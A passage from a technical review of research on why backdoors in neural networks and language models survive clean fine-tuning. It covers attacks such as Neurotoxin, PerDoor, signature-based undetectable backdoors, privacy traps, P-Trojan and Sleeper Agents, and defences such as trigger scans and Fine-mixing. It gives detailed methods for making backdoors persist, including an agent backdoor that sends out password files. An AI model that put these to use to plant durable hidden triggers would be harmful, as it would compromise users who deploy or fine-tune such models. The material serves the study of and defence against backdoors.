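Zhang and colleagues measured durability as lifespan, the number of rounds the backdoor's accuracy stays above a threshold after the attacker's last turn. The threshold was usually 50%, and higher for tasks with two classes. Their ten tasks covered next-word prediction on Reddit posts, sentiment classification and image classification. The attacker controlled one of the ten clients in each attacked round, and the server limited the size of every client's update.

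The table shows backdoor lifespans in a small next-word predictor after 80 attacked rounds. The triggers were phrases about nationalities, skin colour or roads in particular places, which the backdoored model completed with insults.

| Trigger phrases | No parameters avoided | Top 1% avoided | Top 5% avoided | Top 15% avoided | Top 45% avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 44 | 131 | 197 | 132 | 6 |
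| Skin colour | 78 | 120 | 123 | 22 | 1 |
| Roads | 124 | 302 | 235 | 51 | 16 |

When the attacker avoided 45% of the parameters, the backdoor disappeared sooner than an ordinary one, even though avoiding more parameters should leave it with even smaller clean gradients. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the restricted training problem becoming too hard. The backdoor seems to need some of the parameters that the main task also uses, so an attacker can't put all of it where clean gradients are small.

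The gain also depended on how fragile the ordinary backdoor was. With 40 attacked rounds, avoiding the top 5% lengthened the three lifespans from 11, 17 and 18 rounds to 67, 70 and 54. With 100 attacked rounds, the ordinary backdoor for road phrases already lasted 159 rounds, and the restricted one lasted 173. There was little gain in GPT-2 or on IMDb film reviews, where ordinary backdoors were easy to plant. In an image task with 100 classes, the lifespan rose from 943 rounds to 1,723, a smaller proportional increase than with ten classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each honest client there had less data related to the backdoor, so its updates were less likely to erase it.

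The method also worked when the trigger was a single common word. The restricted backdoor then lasted 122 rounds, compared with 32 for an ordinary one. The method needs only parameters that honest clients rarely change much, whereas attacks on rare-word embeddings need a word that those clients rarely use.

When the server added a little random noise to every parameter, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, and the restricted one's fell from 70 to 41. The restricted backdoor lost a larger share of its lifespan, which is some evidence that it had been in parameters that barely changed without the noise.

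Some of the extra lifespan may come from a sturdier backdoor rather than from clean gradients missing it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the highest curvature of the backdoor's loss was 899 for the ordinary attack and 210 for the restricted one. With lower curvature, a small change to the parameters in any direction tends to damage the backdoor less. Testing an attack that avoids a random 5% of the parameters, instead of the top 5%, would help to separate the two explanations.

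### Later attacks that choose their parameters

In *PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022), the attacker observes the shared model for longer before acting. The attacker records the model in each round it joins (30 in the main experiment) and selects parameters that have varied little and seem to matter little to clean accuracy. In one image classifier, about 4 million of the 9.8 million parameters qualified. The attacker then plants the backdoor in a single round.

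Alam and colleagues also found that the selected parameters continued, on average, to vary much less than the others, so past movement helped predict later movement. Over 5,000 further rounds on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's average success rate was 10.5 times that of an ordinary single-round attack.

That ratio overstates what the choice of parameters achieved, because the two attacks also used different triggers. The ordinary attack used a fixed cross in the corner of the image. PerDoor computed a separate disturbance for each image, designed to fool the model even without a backdoor. When Alam and colleagues used these disturbances without restricting the parameters, the attack still lasted reasonably well. Oddly, the test of importance, as written, also selects parameters whose signed gradient is below the layer's average, so a parameter with a large negative gradient counts as unimportant.

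*SAB* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) combines a hidden pattern spread over the whole image with a rule, inspired by Neurotoxin, that leaves out the top 5% of gradient values. On three image datasets, the backdoor faded more slowly than those of two older attacks, but it did eventually fade. Xu and colleagues report that the 5% rule alone also made the backdoor last longer. They reason that honest clients make only small changes to the remaining parameters, but their equation removes the largest values of the attacker's own gradient. If the experiments followed the equation, the attacker avoided the parameters that honest clients change most only where those parameters also had the largest values in the attacker's gradient. The result would then be weak evidence about whether an attacker can make clean gradients miss the backdoor.

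*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adjusts the trigger instead of choosing parameters. As the model changes, the attacker keeps looking for a trigger that separates the backdoor task from the main task, so that training on the main task disturbs the backdoor less.

A more recent result shows how much a backdoor's lifespan depends on the threshold. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), which attacks federated surveillance systems, backdoor accuracy fell quickly to about 40% and then stayed at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent setup, it had still not settled below 20% after 919 rounds. A 50% threshold would give this backdoor a short lifespan, even though it partly survived until the experiment ended.

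### Acting once, without seeing the later training

An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't have these measurements. In federated learning, one round's update helps an attacker predict the next because the same pool of clients is training the same model on the same task. But someone who downloads a model may add a new output layer, choose a different task or use another optimiser, and any of these can change which parameters get large gradients.

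The attacker can still estimate the gradients from a similar dataset, as Kurita and colleagues did for their penalty. But this estimate is for the start of fine-tuning, and the gradients change as the parameters move. In Neurotoxin, the attacker could correct for this by measuring again and strengthening the backdoor in each of at least 40 rounds. PerDoor's attacker changed the model only once, but had watched the same training process beforehand. In both studies, training then continued on the original task, so neither shows that parameters chosen this way would barely change when someone else fine-tunes the model for a different task.

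### A backdoor that opens only for a valid signature

Without taking measurements, an attacker could try to build a backdoor that no clean input can activate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

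The attacker adds a signature checker to the network, alongside the part that does the ordinary task. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it gives its ordinary answer. For example, if the network approves loans, an applicant who had bought a signature from the attacker could hide it in the least significant digits of the numbers in the application.

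The user's data will practically never contain a valid signature, so the checker's final unit is off on every training example. If that unit is a ReLU or a hard threshold, which outputs 1 when its total reaches a set value and 0 otherwise, no gradient passes back into the checker. This is the dormant-unit argument with a much stronger guarantee than Hong and colleagues' guard biases provide, since those still let some clean examples through. In a simpler version of Goldwasser and colleagues' design, which replaces the signature with a checksum of *n* bits, a given input passes by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and they suggest an *n* of about 2,048.

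The checker is also better protected than the unit in the earlier worked example from changes elsewhere in the network, because it can read the input directly and doesn't depend on layers that the user trains. Its weak point is its connection to the rest of the network. Some unit has to select either the checker's answer or the ordinary one, and because this unit handles the ordinary answer on every clean input, fine-tuning on clean data may change its weights.

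### Three copies and a majority vote

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can turn any network *N* into a network *N*′ that gives the same output on every input but has a gradient of zero for every loss (Theorem 5.7). *N*′ is only a constant factor larger than *N*, has one more layer, and takes little time to build. If *N* contains a backdoor, so does *N*′, and gradient descent never changes it.

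The construction places three identical copies of *N* side by side. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and a new final unit takes the majority:

output = 1 if *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ ≥ 3/2, otherwise 0

where *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the outputs of the copies. The proof considers what happens when a single weight changes.

If the weight is inside one copy, the change can affect only that copy's vote. The other two copies still agree and outvote it, so the final output stays the same.

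If the weight belongs to the final unit, the three copies are unchanged and their votes add up to either 0 or 3. The threshold of 3/2 could then move anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing the result. Each vote has a coefficient of 1, and any one coefficient could change to any value above −1/2, because the other two votes still add up to 2 and keep the total above 3/2.

So any one weight can move by almost 3/2 without changing the output. The derivative with respect to each weight is therefore exactly zero, without any rounding, and so is the gradient, which is the list of these derivatives.

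The theorem is correct but has little bearing on ordinary fine-tuning. The whole network is frozen, including the part that does the user's task, so a user training it on new data would see that the loss never changed. An attacker would want only the backdoor to stay fixed while the rest of the network learned normally.

The proof also relies on units with hard thresholds. Such a unit's output is flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent normally can't train a network of these units, even without the three copies. The vote among the copies adds protection at the jumps and against larger changes to one weight. People who train such networks have to replace the true gradient with an artificial one, which the theorem doesn't cover.

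With smooth units, the vote no longer stops the gradient from reaching the copies. Suppose the final unit applies a sigmoid, a smooth version of the threshold, to *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ − 3/2. When all three copies output 1, the slope with respect to each vote is about 0.15. Making the sigmoid ten times steeper reduces the slope to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, but Adam can turn a steady gradient of that size into an almost full-sized step.

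The three copies are identical, so they get identical gradients. Training then changes the same weight in the same way in all three, and they produce the same error. A majority vote can't correct this error because it only protects against a fault in one copy.

Random noise can cause a similar failure, since it changes every weight and may alter two of the votes. Weight decay is another exception, since it changes weights even without a gradient. If decay shrinks a unit's weights and its threshold by the same factor, the unit's decisions stay the same. But many users don't apply decay to thresholds and biases. The final unit would then fail once its coefficients fell below 1/2, because even three votes would no longer reach the threshold of 3/2. With the AdamW settings used earlier, this would take millions of steps, although units inside the copies could fail much sooner if their totals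 were close to their thresholds.

### A backdoor in random features

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for networks whose first-layer weights are random, and prove under a cryptographic assumption that nobody can efficiently detect it. They leave open whether it would survive gradient descent. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Adding the secret key to an input changed the classifier's answer 99.8% of the time with their better settings, while a random key changed it about half the time. They didn't test whether further training removes the backdoor.

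The design suggests the answer depends on which layer the user trains. The key reverses the sign of every first-layer feature, so it reverses the classifier's prediction whatever the output layer's weights are, unless the prediction is too close to the boundary. Retraining only the output layer should therefore leave the backdoor working.

Training the first layer is riskier for the attacker, because every clean input uses those weights and can give them a gradient. The key works only if its product with each feature's weights is close to a whole number plus one half. With Collins and colleagues' settings, the key has ten non-zero entries and a length of about 6.3. If the ten corresponding weights each moved by about 0.0125 in the worst direction, the product would be off by a quarter and the feature would no longer reliably reverse. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, that would take about 625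 full-sized steps in one direction. Real gradients would seldom be so consistent, but the construction does not prevent this drift.

### Units that take one large gradient and then shut

The attacker in *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) uses the user's gradient instead of trying to avoid it. The aim is to steal the fine-tuning data, not to control the model's answers. The attacker changes a model once, publishes it, and later reads training examples from the fine-tuned weights. A stored example has to survive thousands of further updates that the attacker cannot see or influence.

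Each trap is a ReLU unit that only a few inputs activate. When a training example *c* activates it, the gradient of the unit's incoming weights is *e* · *c*, where *e* is again the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. The update therefore writes a scaled copy of the example into the weights. It also changes the unit's total on any other input *x*:

new total = old total − learning rate × *e* × (*c* · *x* + 1)

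The attacker scales the inputs to lie between 0 and 1, so the expression in brackets is always positive. If *e* is positive and large enough, the new total is below zero for every input. The unit then stays off, gets no more gradient, and keeps the stored example until training ends.

The attacker makes *e* large by connecting the trap to the output through a very large weight. An activated trap overwhelms the rest of the network and pushes the answer towards an essentially random class. With *C* classes, this class is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*C*. When it is wrong, reducing the trap's output would reduce the loss, so *e* is positive and the unit shuts. The attacker needs only a rough idea of the user's data. With 10,000 training examples in batches of 50, a trap should respond to more than one example in 10,000 but far fewer than one in 50.

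In a small image classifier with 64 traps, most of the recovered images were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr also recovered recognisable images from a vision transformer and nearly complete sentences from BERT. Each time, they assumed that the user trains the whole model with plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam limits the size of a single step, however large the gradient, so the one update meant to shut a trap could be much smaller.

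The traps were much less reliable in transformers than in the small classifier. Transformers usually use GELU, a smooth activation function that never shuts off completely, so later examples keep changing the weights. GELU's slope can also be negative, so a gradient that should shut the trap can open it further. Feng and Tramèr reduced both problems by making the trap's inputs larger and weakening small outputs. The attack also relies on other weights that receive gradients throughout training, and changes to those weights can break the attack.

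A trap also fails if the random class is correct. The gradient then opens the unit further, so the unit keeps activating on later examples. In a transformer, the resulting gradients can ruin the whole model. Feng and Tramèr therefore used fewer traps than there were classes. They reported transformer results only for runs in which the model remained useful, so the results show that the method can work but don't measure how often it would.

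The method can't directly protect a backdoor that responds to a trigger. A trap keeps its contents because it shuts off for all inputs, but a backdoor's unit must stay off on clean inputs and switch on when the trigger appears.

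## Is a lack of gradient enough to explain why backdoors survive?

If backdoors survive because clean data gives their parameters no gradient, then those parameters should keep the values the attacker set, the backdoor should keep working, and giving the parameters a gradient should remove it. The first prediction follows from how training updates parameters, except that weight decay and leftover momentum in the optimiser can still change them. The other two have to be tested by experiment, and the evidence is mixed.

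Zhang and colleagues found that triggers in the user's data fade most, which fits this explanation. But clean fine-tuning erased the sunglasses backdoor from the 2018 face network, even though that backdoor depended on seldom-used units. Shen and colleagues also found that "the" still worked as a trigger after fine-tuning, even though it was common in the user's data.

### Rare triggers that clean fine-tuning erased

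Cui and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample. They trained three small language models to refuse to answer when a film review ended with a string of 3 to 15 chosen tokens, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after this fine-tuning for three ways of choosing the tokens.

| Model | Rare tokens | Tokens chosen to be easy to learn | Tokens chosen for gradient agreement |
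|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 100% |

The rare-token backdoor never worked well in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so its disappearance there means little. The drop in LLaMA3.2-1B is harder to dismiss. Ordinary reviews seldom contain rare tokens, so those tokens' embedding rows should have received almost no gradient through the input lookup, yet the backdoor nearly vanished.

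Yang and colleagues' single-row backdoors survived similar training, but in that work the attacker had changed only that row. Cui and colleagues' attacker trained the whole model, so much of the backdoor could be in layers that process every review. Fine-tuning can break the backdoor in those layers even if the trigger's rows never change.

The rows may have moved a little in this case, because all three models use one table for both input and output. Cui and colleagues did not report how far any parameter moved. Movement in the rows probably isn't the main cause, though, because the backdoors for the triggers in the last column survived intact with the same shared tables.

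### Gradients that agree with the clean task

The attack in the last column is P-Trojan, which Cui and colleagues designed for persistence. It searches for a trigger whose backdoor the clean gradients will reinforce, rather than keeping those gradients away from the backdoor.

According to RIPPLe's formula, one small step of clean training lowers the backdoor loss if the dot product *a* · *u* of the backdoor gradient *a* and the clean gradient *u* is positive. P-Trojan therefore chooses trigger tokens that make the two gradients point in similar directions. It compares the gradients at the last layer's output vectors, because comparing them over all parameters would take a lot of computation.

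Cui and colleagues report the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.60 for P-Trojan, whose ASR stayed at 100%, and 0.20 for the rare-token trigger, whose ASR fell to 70%. Because 0.20 is still positive, the formula would predict a slightly stronger backdoor, although Cui and colleagues interpret the lower cosine as a conflict between the clean task and the backdoor. The gradients' agreement at the last layer's vectors may not carry over to the parameters or persist over time.

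The triggers in the middle column are a useful control because Cui and colleagues optimised those tokens too, but only to make the backdoor easy to learn. These backdoors all started with an ASR of 100%, but after further training on programming and mathematics, their ASR fell to between 15% and 29%, while P-Trojan's was 99% or 100%. Optimising the trigger is therefore not enough to explain P-Trojan's advantage.

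A fourth attack edited the weights directly. Its ASR was only 49% to 69% at release, but in the two larger models it hardly changed afterwards. If the target was one of the two sentiment labels, an ASR near 50% could be chance, and Cui and colleagues give no ASR for a clean model for comparison.

They also varied how the user trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming and mathematics. "Replay" here means mixing clean film reviews into the new data so the model doesn't forget how to classify them.

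| User's training | ASR | Film-review accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| All parameters, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Some parameters frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

The freezing result fits any explanation in which unchanged parameters preserve a backdoor. The replay result is harder to explain by missing gradients, because replay adds gradients from the task the backdoor attacks, yet the backdoor survived better with replay. Without replay, both the backdoor and the model's performance on film reviews weakened, which suggests that the two depend on some of the same parameters.

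P-Trojan also kept an attack success rate of 100% when Cui and colleagues attacked a mathematics task instead. But they tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacker had clean data from the first dataset the user trained on. They tried one detector, which caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones.

### How strong the backdoor is at the start

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using language models that fix software by reading files and running commands. A comment in the code triggered a command that sent a file of passwords to the attacker. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% with 7 billion and 7% with 30 billion.

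Zhan and colleagues distinguished two properties of the released model, strength and compatibility. Strength is high when the backdoor loss is low. Compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor gradient, so when it is positive, a clean step should strengthen the backdoor. They made many variants of one backdoored model and compared those that differed mostly in one of these properties.

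When compatibility was close to zero, the ASR after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. The first-order formula predicts almost no change in the backdoor loss for any of these models, so it can't explain this range by itself. A strong backdoor may be able to weaken more before the model's answer changes. When strength was nearly constant, more compatible backdoors survived better, with some exceptions.

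They then trained the released models to increase both properties. The table compares the ordinary backdoors with the strengthened ones.

| Model size | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 → 11.5 | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 → 14.3 | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 → 16.1 | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% |

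Strength is on a logarithmic scale, so the increase in the 7-billion model means the backdoor loss fell about thirtyfold. Ordinary backdoors had negative compatibility in all three models, which fits their rapid decline better than P-Trojan's positive cosine for rare tokens does. But the strengthened 30-billion model had higher values for both properties than the 7-billion one and only half its ASR, so the two properties don't predict survival across models.

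The formula also describes only the start of training. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model had a backdoor loss of about 0.00002 at release, so the gradient of that loss was also very small. Most of the damage must have come later, after the parameters had moved and both gradients had changed.

Zhan and colleagues also adapted P-Trojan to the 7-billion-parameter model. Its ASR after clean fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own method. These figures come from an earlier experiment in which some of the attacker's data overlapped with the user's. P-Trojan outperformed the ordinary backdoor, but by a much smaller margin than in Cui and colleagues' tests.

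New clean data weakened the ordinary backdoor more than repeated data did. After 3,100 extra steps on the original examples, the ASR in the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 20% to 17%. Another 3,100 steps on unused examples then reduced it to 2%. This would be expected if a model gets little gradient from data it already fits. However, the new examples were failed attempts at the tasks, while the original ones were successful, so novelty may not be the only cause.

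### A flat region around the backdoor

A backdoor can also survive when its parameters do move, if the movement does little harm to the backdoor. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of backdoored language models by controlled amounts and measured the backdoor loss. After ordinary poisoning, the loss was low only in a narrow, steep-sided region, which they call a basin, so even a modest change from clean fine-tuning could move the model out of it.

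Their attack, BAD-BOOM, widens the basin by training the backdoor to keep working while the weights change slightly, with larger changes to the weights that matter most to it. In Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, the backdoors kept a high ASR after clean fine-tuning on sentiment, mathematics or general instructions. An earlier paper, *Flatness-Aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, used a similar idea after its analysis showed that fine-tuning defences easily move a model out of the backdoored region.

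A second-order approximation shows how this explanation relates to the others. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by *d*, then

change in backdoor loss ≈ *a* · *d* + ½ × *h* × (length of *d*)²

where *h* is the curvature of the backdoor loss in the direction of the change. Each explanation concerns a different part of this formula:

- With missing gradients, *d* is zero for the parameters that the backdoor needs.
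- With agreeing gradients, *a* · *d* is negative, so the change lowers the backdoor loss.
- In a flat region, *h* is small, so the model can move some distance before the backdoor fails.

If the attacker has trained the backdoor well, *a* is close to zero and curvature matters more. If the curvature falls to a quarter of its value, the model can drift twice as far for the same rise in the backdoor loss.

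So the explanations can all be true of the same model. *BadCLIP++* (2026), an attack on models that match images with text, uses both gradient agreement and low curvature to bound how much one step of clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor. The bound requires a small learning rate because the curvature term grows with the square of the step size.

It is also hard to change one of these properties alone. Training for a wide basin may make the backdoor stronger or alter its gradients, so BAD-BOOM's success doesn't prove that width was the cause. The same problem affects Neurotoxin, whose backdoors also had lower curvature than ordinary ones.

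### How backdoors fade over a series of tasks

In continual learning, a model learns one task after another, with methods meant to keep it from forgetting earlier ones. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted backdoors in an image classifier during the first of five tasks. Three common types of backdoor faded during the later tasks. With one learning method, their average ASR over the five tasks was 73% to 75%, while two attacks designed to last averaged 90% and 92%. Heat maps for one picture of a dog showed the common backdoors failing as the classifier's attention shifted from the trigger to the dog's face.

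Guo and colleagues also measured how far weights moved during the later tasks. After the first task, they picked the 200 neurons most important to that task, judged by the squared gradients of its clean loss, and another 200 at random. The weights of the important neurons then changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36. The loss of a backdoor in the important neurons stayed low throughout, while the loss of one in the random neurons rose sharply as soon as the second task began.

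These results connect movement with survival better than most, but the surviving backdoor was in neurons that the network used heavily on clean data from the first task, not in dormant ones. Missing gradients could still explain its survival if the network seldom used those neurons on later tasks. This is plausible because no two tasks shared more than 6.4% of their important neurons, but Guo and colleagues did not report the gradients from the later tasks. The learning method also stores old examples and restricts updates that would harm performance on them, so it may have protected the backdoor along with what the network learned from the first task. Replay may have done the same for P-Trojan.

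In a smaller network trained on digits, five of the six learning methods changed earlier layers more than the last layer, so a backdoor in an early layer would have had no special protection.

### Do larger models keep backdoors better?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave harmfully when the prompt contained a trigger, then gave them standard safety training. Many of the backdoors survived, and the largest models kept them best. In the rare-token results from Cui and colleagues, however, the backdoor survived best in the smallest model, and the results from Zhan and colleagues show no clear trend from 3 to 30 billion parameters.

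Part of the disagreement may come from the type of training. A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, points out that the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, and not for fine-tuning on example answers. Zhan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after clean fine-tuning changed the ASR of ordinary backdoors by at most one point in their main test. They trained for only 150 steps, at a learning rate a hundred times lower than in fine-tuning, so the weights may have moved very little.

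The replication used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which repeated a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. The defenders then fine-tuned them on helpful answers or pirate-style answers. For some models, the attacker used "distilled" examples, made by having a model reason before answering and then removing the reasoning.

| Model | Attacker's examples | Attacker's optimiser | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
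|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Not distilled | Adam | Survived | Survived |

If anything, the smaller model kept its backdoors better. According to the replication, this is weak evidence, because backdoors that other people had put in small models had been easy to remove.

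The two distilled 70-billion-parameter models had the same architecture, the same trigger and similar training data, but the attacker used different optimisers, and only one backdoor survived training on helpful answers. The trigger was absent from the defenders' data in both cases, so its absence can't explain the difference. The optimisers may have stored the backdoor in different parameters or made one backdoor stronger or flatter than the other.

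Backdoors may survive somewhat better in larger models, since *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that larger models tolerate random weight changes better. But this result concerns ordinary abilities, and the same study found that loss still rises steeply in the most harmful directions. Clean fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random, so tolerance of random changes may not protect a backdoor.

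### When the behaviour goes but the parameters stay

Training the models to talk like pirates removed the harmful behaviour in all three 70-billion-parameter models, but the backdoor returned when the defenders trained them to talk normally again. Some backdoors also disappeared early in training on helpful answers and came back later in the same run. A backdoor's parameters can evidently survive even while they don't control the output.

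Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that left out some of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing the old patterns, but the internal features behind those patterns changed much more slowly. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained a backdoor out of an 8-billion-parameter agent. The agent's answer was now harmless, but its middle layers still showed traces of trigger recognition.

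A backdoor can therefore fail even when its trigger detector is intact. Luong and Chen describe one way this can happen, which they call task dominance. Clean training strengthens the correct answer until it outweighs the one that the trigger promotes.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A good test would compare equally strong backdoors in the same model, including some that survive clean fine-tuning and some that don't. During fine-tuning, researchers would record the clean gradient and the movement of every part of the trigger pathway, from the embedding rows to the output layer. They could then change the pathway in ways that should affect the surviving backdoors differently depending on which explanation is correct.

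| Measurement or change | Missing gradients | Agreeing gradients | Flat region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in clean fine-tuning | Almost none in the parameters that matter | Movement that keeps the backdoor loss low | Movement with little effect on the backdoor loss |
| Random changes as large as those elsewhere in the model | Backdoor may fail | Backdoor may fail | Backdoor survives |
| A small clean update with its sign reversed | Almost no effect | Backdoor loss rises | Little effect |

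Training on triggered inputs with correct answers would not help to separate them, because it should remove the backdoor under every explanation.

For backdoors that clean fine-tuning removes, researchers could repeat the fine-tuning with one part of the model frozen at a time. If freezing the middle layers preserves the backdoor, changes in those layers were necessary for its removal. Researchers could also train one part alone to see whether changes there are enough to remove the backdoor. After ordinary fine-tuning, they could restore the attacker's original values in one part and measure the ASR again. Some parts may need to be restored together, since each has adapted to changes in the others.

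Researchers have already done parts of this. Shen and colleagues exchanged the embedding tables of clean and backdoored models, and Wang and colleagues replaced individual experts. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) replaced the output of one feed-forward block at a time with its average in very small models, and replacing any one block removed the backdoor.

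*BadEngram* (2026) reports the most complete set of swaps between backdoored and clean models. It attacked a 14-million-parameter model that looks up stored vectors and uses gates to control how much of each one to add. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs. Replacing the stored vectors with clean ones cut this to 0.15%, while replacing the gates with clean ones barely weakened the backdoor. Putting the attacked memory's outputs into a clean model produced the same 96.6% success rate. These swaps located the backdoor but did not test how it responds to clean fine-tuning.

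Most freezing experiments have addressed other questions. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) froze layers while the attacker was planting a backdoor. Freezing the layers it identified as critical cut the ASR from 79% to 25%, and freezing other layers cut it to 58%. This shows which layers the attacker needed to change, but not which ones a user's training would have to change to remove the backdoor. Cui and colleagues froze parameters during the user's training, but they tested only one freezing scheme, and only on P-Trojan.

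Zhan and colleagues measured how the clean and backdoor gradients interact, but only across the whole model and before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues measured weight movement and compared backdoors in different neurons, but did not report the later gradients or restore any weights. None of these studies measured gradients, measured weight movement and restored weights in the same fine-tuned model.

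## Can defenders find and repair these parameters directly?

A defender can compare a model before and after clean fine-tuning and list the parameters that did not change. If a backdoor survived because clean data produced no gradient for its parameters, the list will include them, along with a great many harmless ones.

The table shows an invented film-review classifier with an eight-token vocabulary. The third column shows how far each embedding row moved while the user fine-tuned the model. The last column shows the distance between each row in the received model and the same row in a trusted reference, such as the original base model.

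| Token | Occurrences in the user's data | Change during fine-tuning | Difference from trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| film | 300 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| dull | 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| fjord | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| quorum | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| zinc | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lathe | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| osprey | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Five rows did not move, and the third column gives no way to tell them apart. If a real vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the user's reviews contain 5,000 of them, the list of unchanged rows would still have 45,000 entries. The list gets far longer once it includes other layers. *TopoTuner* reports that fine-tuning left about 85% of Qwen3-8B's parameters, or about 7 billion, within 10⁻⁶ of their old values. But if a backdoor survived because clean gradients reinforced it, as in P-Trojan, its parameters may not be on the list.

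The trusted reference helps much more, because it shows that somebody changed the row for "quorum" far more than the other unseen rows before the user received the model. This reduces five suspects to one, though it doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since the developer may have trained the model on the minutes of meetings. A defender could also reset every unseen row to its original value, but Zhang and colleagues note in *Fine-mixing* that this may discard what the model has learned about uncommon words.

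### Testing every word

A defender without a trusted reference can look for the trigger in the model's behaviour. Kurita and colleagues inserted each vocabulary word into a sample of texts, measured how often it flipped the predicted label (its label flip rate, or LFR), and plotted the LFR against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. A high LFR is suspicious for a rare word with no bearing on the task, whereas a word such as "excellent" may flip a short negative review for good reason.

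In the sentiment and toxicity classifiers, the trigger words were easy to tell apart from other rare words. They were harder to pick out in the spam filter, where the attack had flipped only 58% of messages. The scan works no matter where the backdoor sits along the trigger pathway, because it measures only the model's answers. But it needs a small set of labels, and a chatbot's open-ended answers have no label to flip.

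The scan misses triggers of several words. If the backdoor responds only when two words appear together, as in one version of Li and colleagues' layerwise attack, neither word alone has an unusual LFR. Testing every pair is impractical. With 30,000 words and a sample of 100 texts, the defender has to run the model 3 million times to test single words and about 45 billion times to test pairs. Kurita and colleagues expected multi-word triggers to require better defences.

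### Comparing embedding rows with a clean original

*Fine-mixing* addresses the case where a third party has fine-tuned BERT and the defender can download the clean original. The defender also has 64 clean labelled examples. The method resets suspicious embedding rows and replaces many of the other weights with the original ones.

The embedding step, called E-PUR, gives each word a score:

score = length of the change in the word's row / log(max(*f*, 20))

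Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in a large body of ordinary text. The minimum of 20 keeps very small logarithms from inflating the scores of the rarest words.

The division corrects for the rows of common words moving more during training. Zhang and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a random walk in which a row takes one step each time its word appears. In their model, a row's distance from its start grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For most words, the number of steps should be roughly proportional to *f*. But the attacker inserts the trigger into many training examples, so its row takes far more steps than the rows of other words with a similar *f*. If it takes 10,000 steps instead of 10, it should end up four times as far from its start, because log 10,000 is four times log 10. An attacker who edits the row directly can move it even further.

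This argument is rough because it ignores the difference in size between the attacker's dataset and the large body of text, which matters most for rare words. Still, the measured gap was clear in a backdoored classifier of SST-2 film reviews, where the trigger word scored 0.4353 and all other words scored below 0.1. This was one trigger in one model, but E-PUR doesn't need such a clean separation, because it resets the 200 rows with the highest scores. Resetting more than 1,000 rows slightly lowered clean accuracy in some tests.

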